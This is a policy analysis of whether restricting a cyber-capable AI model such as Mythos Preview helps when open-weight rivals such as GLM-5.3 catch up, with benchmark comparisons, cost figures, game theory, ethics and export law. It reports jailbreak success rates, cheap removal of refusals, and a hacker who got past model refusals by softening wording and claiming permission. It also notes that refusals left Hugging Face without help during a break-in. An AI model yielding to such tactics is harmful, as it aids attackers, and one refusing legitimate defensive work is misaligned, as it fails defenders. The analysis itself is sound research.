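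Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, the remaining barriers to using it are money and skill. Both attackers and defenders use freely available AI. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Dream found in August that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's model broke into its systems.

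### How researchers estimate the lag

Lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Researchers estimate it by giving both kinds of model the same tests, finding an earlier closed model that did about as well as the open-weight one, and counting the months between the two releases.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag for hacking. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from some that a data analyst might manage to some for experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu) released in June, did about as well as two closed models from February, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight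 model, was five months behind.

On AISI's simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got no further than Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore combines results from two kinds of test, and is not a margin of error. AISI gave the network result less weight because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it failed to sustain a long plan. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a longer lag of six to ten months.

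Epoch AI estimates the lag for AI in general, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025, it estimated a lag of three months. In May 2026, it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The general lag grew slightly over roughly the period in which AISI saw the hacking lag shrink.

These estimates are less exact than they look. In Epoch's data, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with an uncertainty range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of GPT-5, which was eight months older, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. Averaging over several models reduces this uncertainty, but an argument about one restriction usually depends on one rival model.

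In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in hacking alone. *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch's findings, gives this as the lag for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index. This is longer than most of AISI's range from July, but it doesn't show that the lag grew over the summer, because the two organisations used different tests.

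All these figures measure lags only for capability levels that open-weight models have already reached. When AISI published its estimate in July, Mythos Preview was more than three months old and no open-weight model had matched it at building exploits. So the lag for that skill was at least three months, and its full length was still unknown. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

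The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview when Z.ai published the parameters around the end of August, the lag was about six months from February, when Amodei said the delay began, less than five from the April announcement, and less than three from June, when Fable 5 went on sale. The time gained by the restriction should be measured from when Anthropic would otherwise have released the model, which was February by Amodei's account.

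### General scores and specific skills

People often judge whether an open-weight model has caught up from its overall ranking, which can hide a large gap in the skill that a company restricted. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on nine benchmarks in July, including these six:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (%) | Mythos Preview (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics for high-school students | 98.6 | 99.5 |
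| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2, the open-weight model, and Mythos Preview score almost the same in mathematics and science because both are close to the maximum. At building exploits, GLM-5.2 scored little more than a third as much as Mythos Preview. An average over all nine benchmarks hides that gap, because it is 71 percent for GLM-5.2 and 85 percent for Mythos Preview, which makes GLM-5.2 look like a slightly weaker substitute.

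CAISI ranks models using item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so a task every model can do has little effect on the ranking. On the resulting scale, a model with 400 more points than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. This method handles easy tests better than a plain average does, but a single number still can't show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another.

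Kimi K3 ranked near the best American models overall when it came out in July 2026, but it was much weaker at hacking. In joint testing by AISI and CAISI, it scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent.

Even those figures overstate K3's ability, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress towards controlling a program. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 did not reach the final stage, running code of its own choosing, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20. In the simulated network attack, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

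K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models had managed six or seven. An attacker with a weakly defended target and plenty of time might therefore have found it useful. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security research firm Irregular, also found K3 much more reliable on long tasks than earlier open-weight models. On Irregular's hardest set of problems, K3 made progress but had no verified successes. In July, someone could fairly have cited K3 as a substitute for the best closed models for attacking poorly protected networks, but not for breaking into a modern browser.

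The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse at exploits than expected from its general results. This is plausible, because a company that imitates a closed model can copy only what the model will produce. If safeguards block requests for exploits, the imitator collects many good answers about mathematics and programming but few examples of complete attacks. Moonshot has not published enough about K3's training to show whether this is the cause.

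General scores can also make an open-weight model look further behind on a particular capability than it is. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

### The closest matches to Mythos

Claims that an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos began in the summer. On July 1, Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 performed roughly as well as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, based on tests by Semgrep and reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The tests measured how well the models found flaws in targeted pieces of software. A week later, CAISI's exploit results showed that GLM-5.2 did not match Mythos at building attacks.

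GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai announced it on August 14, two months after GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai used the same base model for both and attributed every gain to post-training, the later stage in which developers teach an existing model particular skills. Post-training is much faster than building a model from scratch, so a large gap in one skill may close within weeks.

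Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, a test of detecting vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Mythos 5 was well ahead at building exploits, scoring 78.0 percent on ExploitBench to GLM-5.3's 54.4 and completing 247 attacks to GLM-5.3's 130 in a six-hour version of ExploitGym. Developers tend to publish figures that make their models look good, so Z.ai's admission of a gap in exploits is more convincing than its claim of a tie in detection.

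On September 29, Anthropic published its own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) recalled the company's expectation that other developers would catch up and wrote that "those models have now arrived". Vonk (2026) reported the main figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks that required taking control of other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent, Mythos Preview on 6 percent, and Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 on none.

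The difference between 50 and 56 is too small to show which model is better, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much in more than half of such tests. The second test is weaker evidence of a tie, because it had so few successes that it could easily miss a real difference. It is better evidence that both models had passed a level that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had not.

Anthropic's staff also tried GLM-5.3 on a task more like a real attack. One researcher had it work for a day on a private copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising. GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Unlike ExploitBench, this tested finding and exploiting flaws together, but it was a single trial with an expert in charge.

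Anthropic had mixed interests in publishing these results. *A year to fix security*, a post on jyn.dev, points out that the company has a financial reason to discourage people from using open models, though it says Anthropic was right in this case. But by publishing, Anthropic also conceded that a free model was now nearly as good as one it had called exceptional in April.

Evidence from outside both companies broadly supports a close match, but not full parity with the best closed models. Fasano and colleagues cite a September 17 assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October, Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result for any open-weight model the firm had tested but behind the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,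 researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, which would make it less dependable for attackers and ordinary users.

Epoch's estimate of six to seven months is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's figures. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's August launch is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch combined several benchmarks while Anthropic chose two, so GLM-5.3 may have been stronger on those two than at hacking as a whole. The safest conclusion is that by September GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at turning known flaws into exploits, and that it was still behind Mythos 5.

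### Missing refusals

Before publishing an open-weight model, a developer can train it to refuse harmful requests. CAISI found that this training gave little protection against someone who didn't announce a criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used well-known tricks to get around refusals. But when they asked it to build exploits in 10 ExploitBench tasks, without saying they meant harm, it never refused in up to 300 turns. Security professionals ask for the same work, so a developer can't train the model to refuse it without losing legitimate users.

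The safeguards on other open-weight models were little more effective. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks in the joint British and American tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks but complied when the testers asked again a few times.

Fasano and colleagues compared these safeguards with those of Anthropic's closed Claude models in simulated attacks. Simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the test, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product, and more elaborate techniques might succeed. Even so, the comparison shows why two models with the same ExploitBench score can differ greatly in how useful they are to a criminal.

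Attackers can also remove the refusals altogether. Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, but only one person has to pay it, since everyone else can download the result. Le Fil IA (2026), a French AI news site, reports that unrestricted versions were already circulating online by the end of September.

### The cost of running an open-weight model

Downloading a large model is free, but running it takes a lot of computer memory. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. CAISI used a compressed version that stores each parameter in one byte, so the parameters alone take up 744 gigabytes. NVIDIA's H200, one of the processors CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least six H200s. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026), and would need about 20 H200s at the same compression. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller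 version of GLM-5.3 with 320 billion parameters, would need three.

Few amateurs could afford that equipment, but an attacker can rent processors by the hour or pay a hosting company per token. Hosting is cheaper for occasional use, although the host may notice an attack and close the account. A hosted open-weight model therefore resembles a closed model with safeguards, except that a banned customer can use the same model elsewhere.

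AISI compared the cost of hacking with open-weight and closed models. A network attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on short tasks that both models always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. The figures also cover only work that the cheaper model could do reliably, and a low price per token doesn't help an attacker whose model can't complete the attack.

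By the autumn, open-weight models could complete some serious attacks at prices many criminals could afford. According to Le Fil IA, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Zhipu's own rates. That figure excludes spending on failed attempts, so it isn't comparable to the roughly $1,400 per exploited flaw for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which includes failures.

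Epoch's Firefox tests are closer to the conditions an attacker would face. Mozilla publishes some security fixes before they reach users, and a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from a victim. Because the fixes revealed where the flaws were, these attacks do not show how well the model finds unknown flaws, but real attackers can read the same fixes.

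Hardware is also becoming less of a barrier. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards were a year or less behind the best models in general performance. Hacking skills might take longer to fit into a small model, but if they followed the same pattern, someone could run a model like Mythos Preview on a home computer by about the spring of 2027.

### The date of the comparison

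When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, no open-weight model was known to have similar skill at building exploits. Kimi K3 did not change that in July, but GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview's skill by the end of the summer. The restriction therefore had a sound basis in April as far as open-weight models were concerned.

In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that the match would take six to twelve months, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters less than four months later. A critic can use this to argue that continuing to restrict Mythos Preview prevented little harm after September, but not that the original decision was pointless.

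Every use of the availability test therefore needs a date. For open-weight models, it should be the day people could first download the parameters. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 but scheduled the release of its parameters for July 27. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks after the announcement while security partners evaluated the model. Until it released them, Z.ai could still cut off a customer's access.

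The comparison also needs a date for the restricted model. By September, GLM-5.3 was good evidence about a restriction on Mythos Preview but much weaker evidence about one on Mythos 5. Chinese developers released GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in three successive months, so anyone using the test that summer would have had to repeat the comparison about monthly.

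## Reasons to restrict what others already offer

A developer that cares about safety may have reasons to restrict its model even when a rival model is nearly as capable. It may want to give defenders more time, avoid adding an easier source of the capability, or encourage other developers to hold back too. It may also refuse on principle to supply a harmful tool, or doubt that the rival model is that capable. Each reason depends on premises that may be false.

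### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's main argument for withholding Mythos Preview has three premises:

1. Attackers do not yet have a model that is as useful to them as the restricted one.
2. Defenders can use the restricted model to find and repair serious flaws.
3. The repairs reach the computers that run the software before attackers catch up.

If anyone can already download an equal model, the argument's first premise is false and defenders no longer have a head start. The argument can still hold when the match is only partial, as in April 2026, when it covered finding flaws but not building attacks. If the lag is four to seven months, as AISI estimated for hacking, defenders would have until roughly the autumn.

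Anthropic and its partners quickly found more flaws than they could repair. In its progress report of May 22, Anthropic wrote that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the flaws in open-source software that the model rated as serious, and 1,587 were real. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relayed the public tally of repairs, which showed that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6 percent. For the 530 most serious flaws, it knew of 75 patches, or 14 percent.

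Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches. Software makers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that time was left. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Many maintainers also had more reports than they could handle. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier found the low number "weird" and complained that Anthropic would not release the details.

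Later figures make the 90-day explanation less convincing. By November 2, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches, about 12 percent (Anthropic, 2026). The 90 days for everything disclosed by May 22 had run out in August. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, 61 percent of the early reports would still have had no known patch. Some of these were probably false alarms, since Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, but even where a patch exists, it protects only the people who install it.

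Companies that own their code patched flaws faster. In May, a release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. That supports the critics, because these customers made a lot of progress without Mythos. However, Anthropic says public models miss the most sophisticated flaws.

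A few months were therefore much more useful to large companies than to volunteers. Partial repair also gives less protection than the percentages suggest, because an attacker may need only one remaining flaw. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* makes the related point that infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals may take years to secure.

The third premise is weaker still, because repairing a flaw can reveal it, as Epoch AI's Firefox tests with GLM-5.3 showed. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the fastest attempt took 12 hours. On the most recent versions, the model also needed a separate, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections, and Mozilla repaired that flaw on October 27. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them.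 The researchers recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they can deploy them. Without such changes, a burst of repairs just before attackers get an equally capable model could give them a list of targets.

### Black October

In October 2026, a wave of newly disclosed critical flaws, which some called "Black October", tested predictions about what would happen once attackers had such models. One flaw, PHP2Shell, was in PHP, a programming language many websites use. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attacks began on October 17, four days before the patches came out, and that mass activity followed shortly after the patches. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP anyway.

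Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, had to reconsider a prediction because of these events. In April, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he had called the delay before open models reproduce a closed model's abilities "a total blessing". He estimated that running a model like Mythos would require around 100 data-centre processors and cost about $10,000 a day, too much for most amateurs. A few weeks before Black October, he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April as an open-weight model. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached that level and little had visibly changed in the month or so since its release.

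On October 30, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability. He still thought talk of disaster had been exaggerated. Emergency responders were overstretched, but he took that as a sign the system was working. He also noted that the Firefox attack requires someone to visit a malicious website, so building the exploit is only one of several steps.

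Lambert's comparison leaves out the time between April and the end of August, when GLM-5.3's parameters became available. Defenders were repairing software during those months, so the restriction he thought unnecessary may have contributed to the calm in September. The patching figures limit how much of that calm the restriction can explain, at least for open-source software. Black October is also inconclusive. A wave of disclosures may be good news, because defenders who search with AI produce them too. Attacks that start before a patch exists are more worrying, but people found and exploited unknown flaws long before AI could help.

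He expected that a leak in April would have made attacks increase sooner, without causing a sudden jump in risk. That is compatible with the case for a head start, which requires only that a later wave of attacks does less damage than an earlier one. The evidence so far suggests that a leak in April would have been harmful but not catastrophic, and that the delay had some value, mainly to organisations able to use it.

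### Another source for attackers

Releasing a capability that is already available elsewhere can still bring it to more attackers. People may choose one of two equally capable models because they already know it or because it is easier to set up. Some attackers who would never have bothered with the existing model may use a new one, and others may do more damage with the new one. If so, withholding the new model prevents that extra harm.

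Uren describes an attacker of this kind in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. A young man in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS Research obtained his working files and found that he often typed vague requests and let Claude work out the attack. He was careless enough to edit his own CV on a hacked computer he was using for the attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He got past these objections by softening his wording and insisting he had permission. Someone like him gains a lot from a polished product that fills in what he doesn't know.

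Uren draws nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks the same man could now do just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local computer, and he calls the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". But an amateur who could switch to another model might not get around to it. Uren's own newsletter has some evidence on this from police operations against sellers of malicious software. When police shut down some of these services, customers moved to a rival called Rhadamanthys, and when police shut that down in November 2025, its customers had newer alternatives. The security firm Proofpoint found that customers still had to spend time and effort adapting their attacks. The benefit was often temporary, though, and Bumblebee, a program for delivering malware, was back within five months.

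The comparison with AI is imperfect, because criminals had built their methods around the services that police closed. Withholding a model they have never used only denies them a more convenient option, without forcing them to rebuild anything.

Fasano and colleagues made a similar argument about a competitor's model. They judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the capabilities available to attackers, although Anthropic already had models that were at least as skilled. This is plausible because attackers could use GLM-5.3 with far fewer obstacles. Anthropic also has less reason to withhold a well-guarded model once GLM-5.3 is free, since attackers who want to avoid obstacles already have a better choice.

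Restricting a model because it is easier to use than the alternatives may not protect anyone for long. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, a post on Joshua Saxe's newsletter, predicts that criminals will sell online access to open-weight models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. An amateur could then rent an unrestricted model without installing anything, so another official product would add little to the risk.

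### Two developers who wait for each other

A restriction that achieves little alone may achieve a lot if other developers adopt it too, but none will start if each waits for the others to go first. The ratchet objection is about this situation, in which every release looks harmless because of the other releases.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers A and B have equally dangerous models and nobody else does. If both release, attackers cause $100 million of harm. If one releases and the other restricts, most attackers use the released model, and the harm falls only to $95 million. If both restrict, it falls to $20 million. Restricting costs a developer $10 million in lost sales. Each developer cares about public harm as much as its own lost sales, so its total loss is the sum of the two.

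| | B releases | B restricts |
|---|---|---|
| A releases | Harm $100m. A loses 100, B loses 100 | Harm $95m. A loses 95, B loses 105 |
| A restricts | Harm $95m. A loses 105, B loses 95 | Harm $20m. A loses 30, B loses 30 |

If A is sure B will release, A does better by releasing too, since 100 is less than 105. If A is sure B will restrict, A does much better by restricting, since 30 is less than 95. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because both developers want to cooperate and each needs only some assurance that the other will.

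If the chance that B restricts is p, A expects to lose 105 − 75p by restricting and 100 − 5p by releasing, so restricting is better whenever p is above 1/14, or about 7 percent. A developer that goes first can therefore have a good reason to restrict even if its own restriction prevents only $5 million of harm, provided that it has some chance of getting the other to restrict too.

The result is different if each developer counts only a tenth of the public harm. If the other releases, restricting costs a developer $19.5 million, against $10 million for releasing. If the other restricts, restricting costs it $12 million, against $9.5 million for releasing. Both will therefore release whatever they expect the other to do, even though joint restraint would spare the public $80 million of harm for $20 million in lost sales. Only an outside rule or payment would change their decision.

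The argument also fails if a third developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model, because A and B could then both restrict their models and prevent almost nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to legislation in *AI #179 Part 2*, arguing that a bill can't deal with catastrophic cyber threats if it lets anyone publish any open model.

Events in 2026 give this reason limited support. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defensive security work with a trusted-access programme. Willison called it OpenAI's answer to Mythos. But OpenAI was giving vetted users a more permissive model, not withholding a stronger one, and it soon put GPT-5.5 on general sale. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios, which was a real but small step for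 an open-weight developer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the lasting vetted access at OpenAI and Anthropic. Restraint spread somewhat among companies that could profit from controlled access, but hardly at all among those that give their models away. The companies that did show restraint may have been reacting to the same danger rather than to Anthropic's example.

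### Complicity and the no-difference argument

People who refuse to take part in something harmful are often told that someone else will do it anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reply in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He named the opposing view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie might dominate the world, "but not through me". A developer who holds this view could refuse to help attackers while accepting that they will find help elsewhere.

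Glover also showed how a harm can be hard to notice when many people each cause a small part of it. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where each of a hundred people has a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet together they take everyone's lunch. Glover thought it absurd to say the bandits had done nothing wrong. Each had caused a share of the harm, even if nobody could have noticed that share by itself.

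The philosopher Bernard Williams's case of George the chemist, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), is closer to a developer's situation. George has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health, and has small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague replies that the work will continue without him and that the post would otherwise go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously. If only the consequences matter, George should apparently accept, since his family would benefit and the weapons would develop more slowly. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do. He also argued that someone who must drop his deepest commitments whenever others' plans make that useful hardly has any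 commitments.

Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, reached a similar conclusion without relying on personal integrity. In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference alone. To avoid blaming bystanders, he held responsible only the smallest group who would have prevented the harm by all acting differently. By that standard, two developers that both supply an attacker can share responsibility, like the owners of the asbestos mines.

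These arguments support a narrower restriction than the one on Mythos Preview. Someone who sells a gun to a person planning murder is complicit, but a shop that sells kitchen knives usually isn't, even though a few customers will misuse them. Most people who want a strong AI model want it for ordinary work. So avoiding complicity is a good reason to refuse requests from likely attackers, but a weaker reason to keep the model from everyone else. The case for a wider restriction is stronger if a developer can't tell attackers from honest customers, as in the sessions of the hacker in Addis Ababa.

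Critics can also object that a refusal which helps nobody is self-indulgent. If withholding a model leaves defenders worse off without hindering attackers, the developer keeps its record clean while others bear the consequences. Williams's example is hard because George's refusal would likewise make things somewhat worse.

This is awkward for Anthropic, whose argument that careful developers should stay in the race resembles the older chemist's. A company can consistently accept that reasoning for building a model and still refuse to serve attackers, but it would have to explain why it judges only the first decision by its consequences.

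### Uncertainty about the match

A developer has to decide whether to restrict a capability before it knows everything its rivals can do. In April 2026, people had reason to think that Anthropic was well ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* mentioned reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. Comparisons with GPT-5.5 then gave conflicting results, which Epoch AI could not explain until June. Anthropic could have overestimated or underestimated its lead.

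The argument from uncertainty also requires that a mistaken release be worse than a mistaken restriction, and harder to undo. This is clearly true of open-weight models. It is less true of a closed model, which a company can withdraw within hours, although attackers can still use any exploits they have already built.

Testing also reduces uncertainty, so a developer that keeps citing uncertainty without running tests is choosing to stay uncertain. In the earlier example, a 10 percent chance that the match was false made withholding the model worth up to $200 million. If two months of tests reduce that chance to 1 percent, withholding it is worth up to $20 million. A restriction that was sensible before the tests may then cost more than it is worth.

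*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes that uncertainty about hacking calls for any caution. It argues that governments prepare badly for disasters but react strongly to the first serious one, so people should press for early action only where waiting would be too late. The post puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that category but not criminal hacking, which it says would cause billions of dollars in damage, a panic and then a ban long before the internet collapsed. This is a reasonable argument against spending political effort on banning open models now. It is less persuasive as advice to a developer about to publish one, because a later ban could not recall a model that had already been released.

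### The cost to defenders

Each of these reasons has to outweigh the loss to people who would have used the model for protection. Krikorian makes the critics' case in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. He is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox. He was writing about the government's shutdown in June, but his argument also applies to a company's own limits. He accepts that friction and time are worth something, "but friction is not safety", and he argues that the real danger is the underfunded code that such models could help repair.

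Hugging Face's experience in July supports him. The company turned to GLM-5.2 during the break-in because American models had declined to help. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats this as a reversal of the usual story that closed models are safe and open ones are dangerous. The episode is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders in an emergency. Vetted access might have avoided the problem if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand, but victims of an attack seldom know in advance that they will need it.

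However, there is some tension between the critics' claims that a restriction is useless against attackers and that it seriously harms defenders. If an equal model is freely available, defenders can use it too, as Hugging Face did, so the restriction does them little harm. Both claims can be true only if attackers find it easier to switch models than defenders do. That may well be the case, since a bank may have rules against using Chinese models or need months to approve a new supplier, while a criminal can try one the same evening. But critics need evidence of how the two groups behave to support this, because a comparison of models alone can't show it.

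### Predictions an outsider could test

Critics are also right to distrust a reason that could justify any restriction at any time. A developer can always say that it is uncertain or refuses to be complicit. These reasons are more credible when they lead to predictions that could turn out false.

| Reason | What outsiders should see if it is sound or sincere | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
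| Head start | Users install repairs for serious flaws before attackers get an equal model | Most flaws stay open, or public models find and fix them just as fast |
| Another source | Attackers take up a well-known new model even though an equal one is free | Attackers already prefer the free model |
| Collective action | Rivals adopt similar limits, and the developer supports rules that bind itself | Nobody follows, and the developer wants rules only for others |
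| Complicity | The developer refuses dangerous work even for valuable customers | It sells the same help to anyone who pays enough |
| Uncertainty | The developer tests rival models promptly and changes its limits in response | It runs no comparisons, or ignores them |

The head start is the easiest to check. Lawfare doubted that holding back Mythos or GPT-5.5 for 90 days would achieve much, and suggested that the government instead track how many previously unknown flaws each new model finds, how severe they are, whether software makers patch them, and what older and open-weight models can find. Anthropic's public tally already covers part of this for open-source projects, but it doesn't show how many users installed the patches.

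Claims about another source can be tested in principle, but only police and security firms see enough attacks to know which models criminals use, and a rise in attacks after a release could have other causes. The table's figures suggest that the collective action argument holds only for a limited time. A developer that needs only a 7 percent chance of being followed can reasonably restrict first, but it can no longer claim even that chance after several rivals have released equal models.

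Comparisons with public models are easy to run, so whether a company runs them can show whether it takes uncertainty seriously. A wish to avoid complicity is harder to check because it doesn't depend on a prediction about harm. If a company loses a large customer's contract because it refuses to build attacks, outsiders have some reason to believe it has this motive. Selling the capability to vetted defenders is also consistent with avoiding complicity, so Anthropic's income from Project Glasswing neither confirms nor refutes that motive.

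## When a government restricts what is available elsewhere

If a company is willing to lose customers over a restriction, that is some evidence about its motive. Officials who order a restriction bear hardly any of the burden, which falls on companies and their users, so outsiders need other evidence of what the officials wanted. Lawyers have long dealt with this problem, because courts, trade tribunals and export agencies often compare what a government restricts with what it leaves alone or cannot reach. They use some of these comparisons to test whether a restriction works and others to test whether its stated purpose is the real one.

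### Foreign availability

A ban on exporting a machine achieves little if a foreign company sells an equally good one. US law calls this foreign availability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* lets an exporter ask the Commerce Department to lift a national security control on this ground. The exporter has to show that the destination country can actually get the item, that the item comes from a source outside US jurisdiction, that the supply is large enough to make the American control ineffective, and that the quality is comparable. Comparable quality covers function, performance, service life and any other attribute relevant to the control's purpose. If officials control a model because it can build exploits, a foreign model that only finds flaws is not comparable.

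The Secretary of Commerce normally has four months to decide. After finding foreign availability, the Secretary lifts the control or grants the licence, unless the President decides that national security requires the restriction anyway. In that case, the President must negotiate with the foreign government to end the supply. In 2015, for instance, the department found that China could already get comparable machines for etching computer chips, because a Chinese company made them. The procedure tests only whether a control works, so an exporter can win without anyone examining why officials wanted it.

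The rules also guard against a version of the ratchet problem. An exporter can challenge a licence refusal by citing foreign availability, but the Secretary will not approve a sale that would itself make the control ineffective. Exporters also cannot use a series of small approved sales to build up the supply that would justify lifting the control.

These rules were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026. They cite the Export Administration Act of 1979 as their authority, and Congress repealed most of that act in 2018 but kept the existing regulations in force. The replacement act, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also requires a process for comparing the quality and quantity of foreign items with controlled ones. But it omits the old act's detailed deadlines and exempts most export control decisions from the usual judicial review, so an exporter would find it hard to get a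 court to enforce the comparison.

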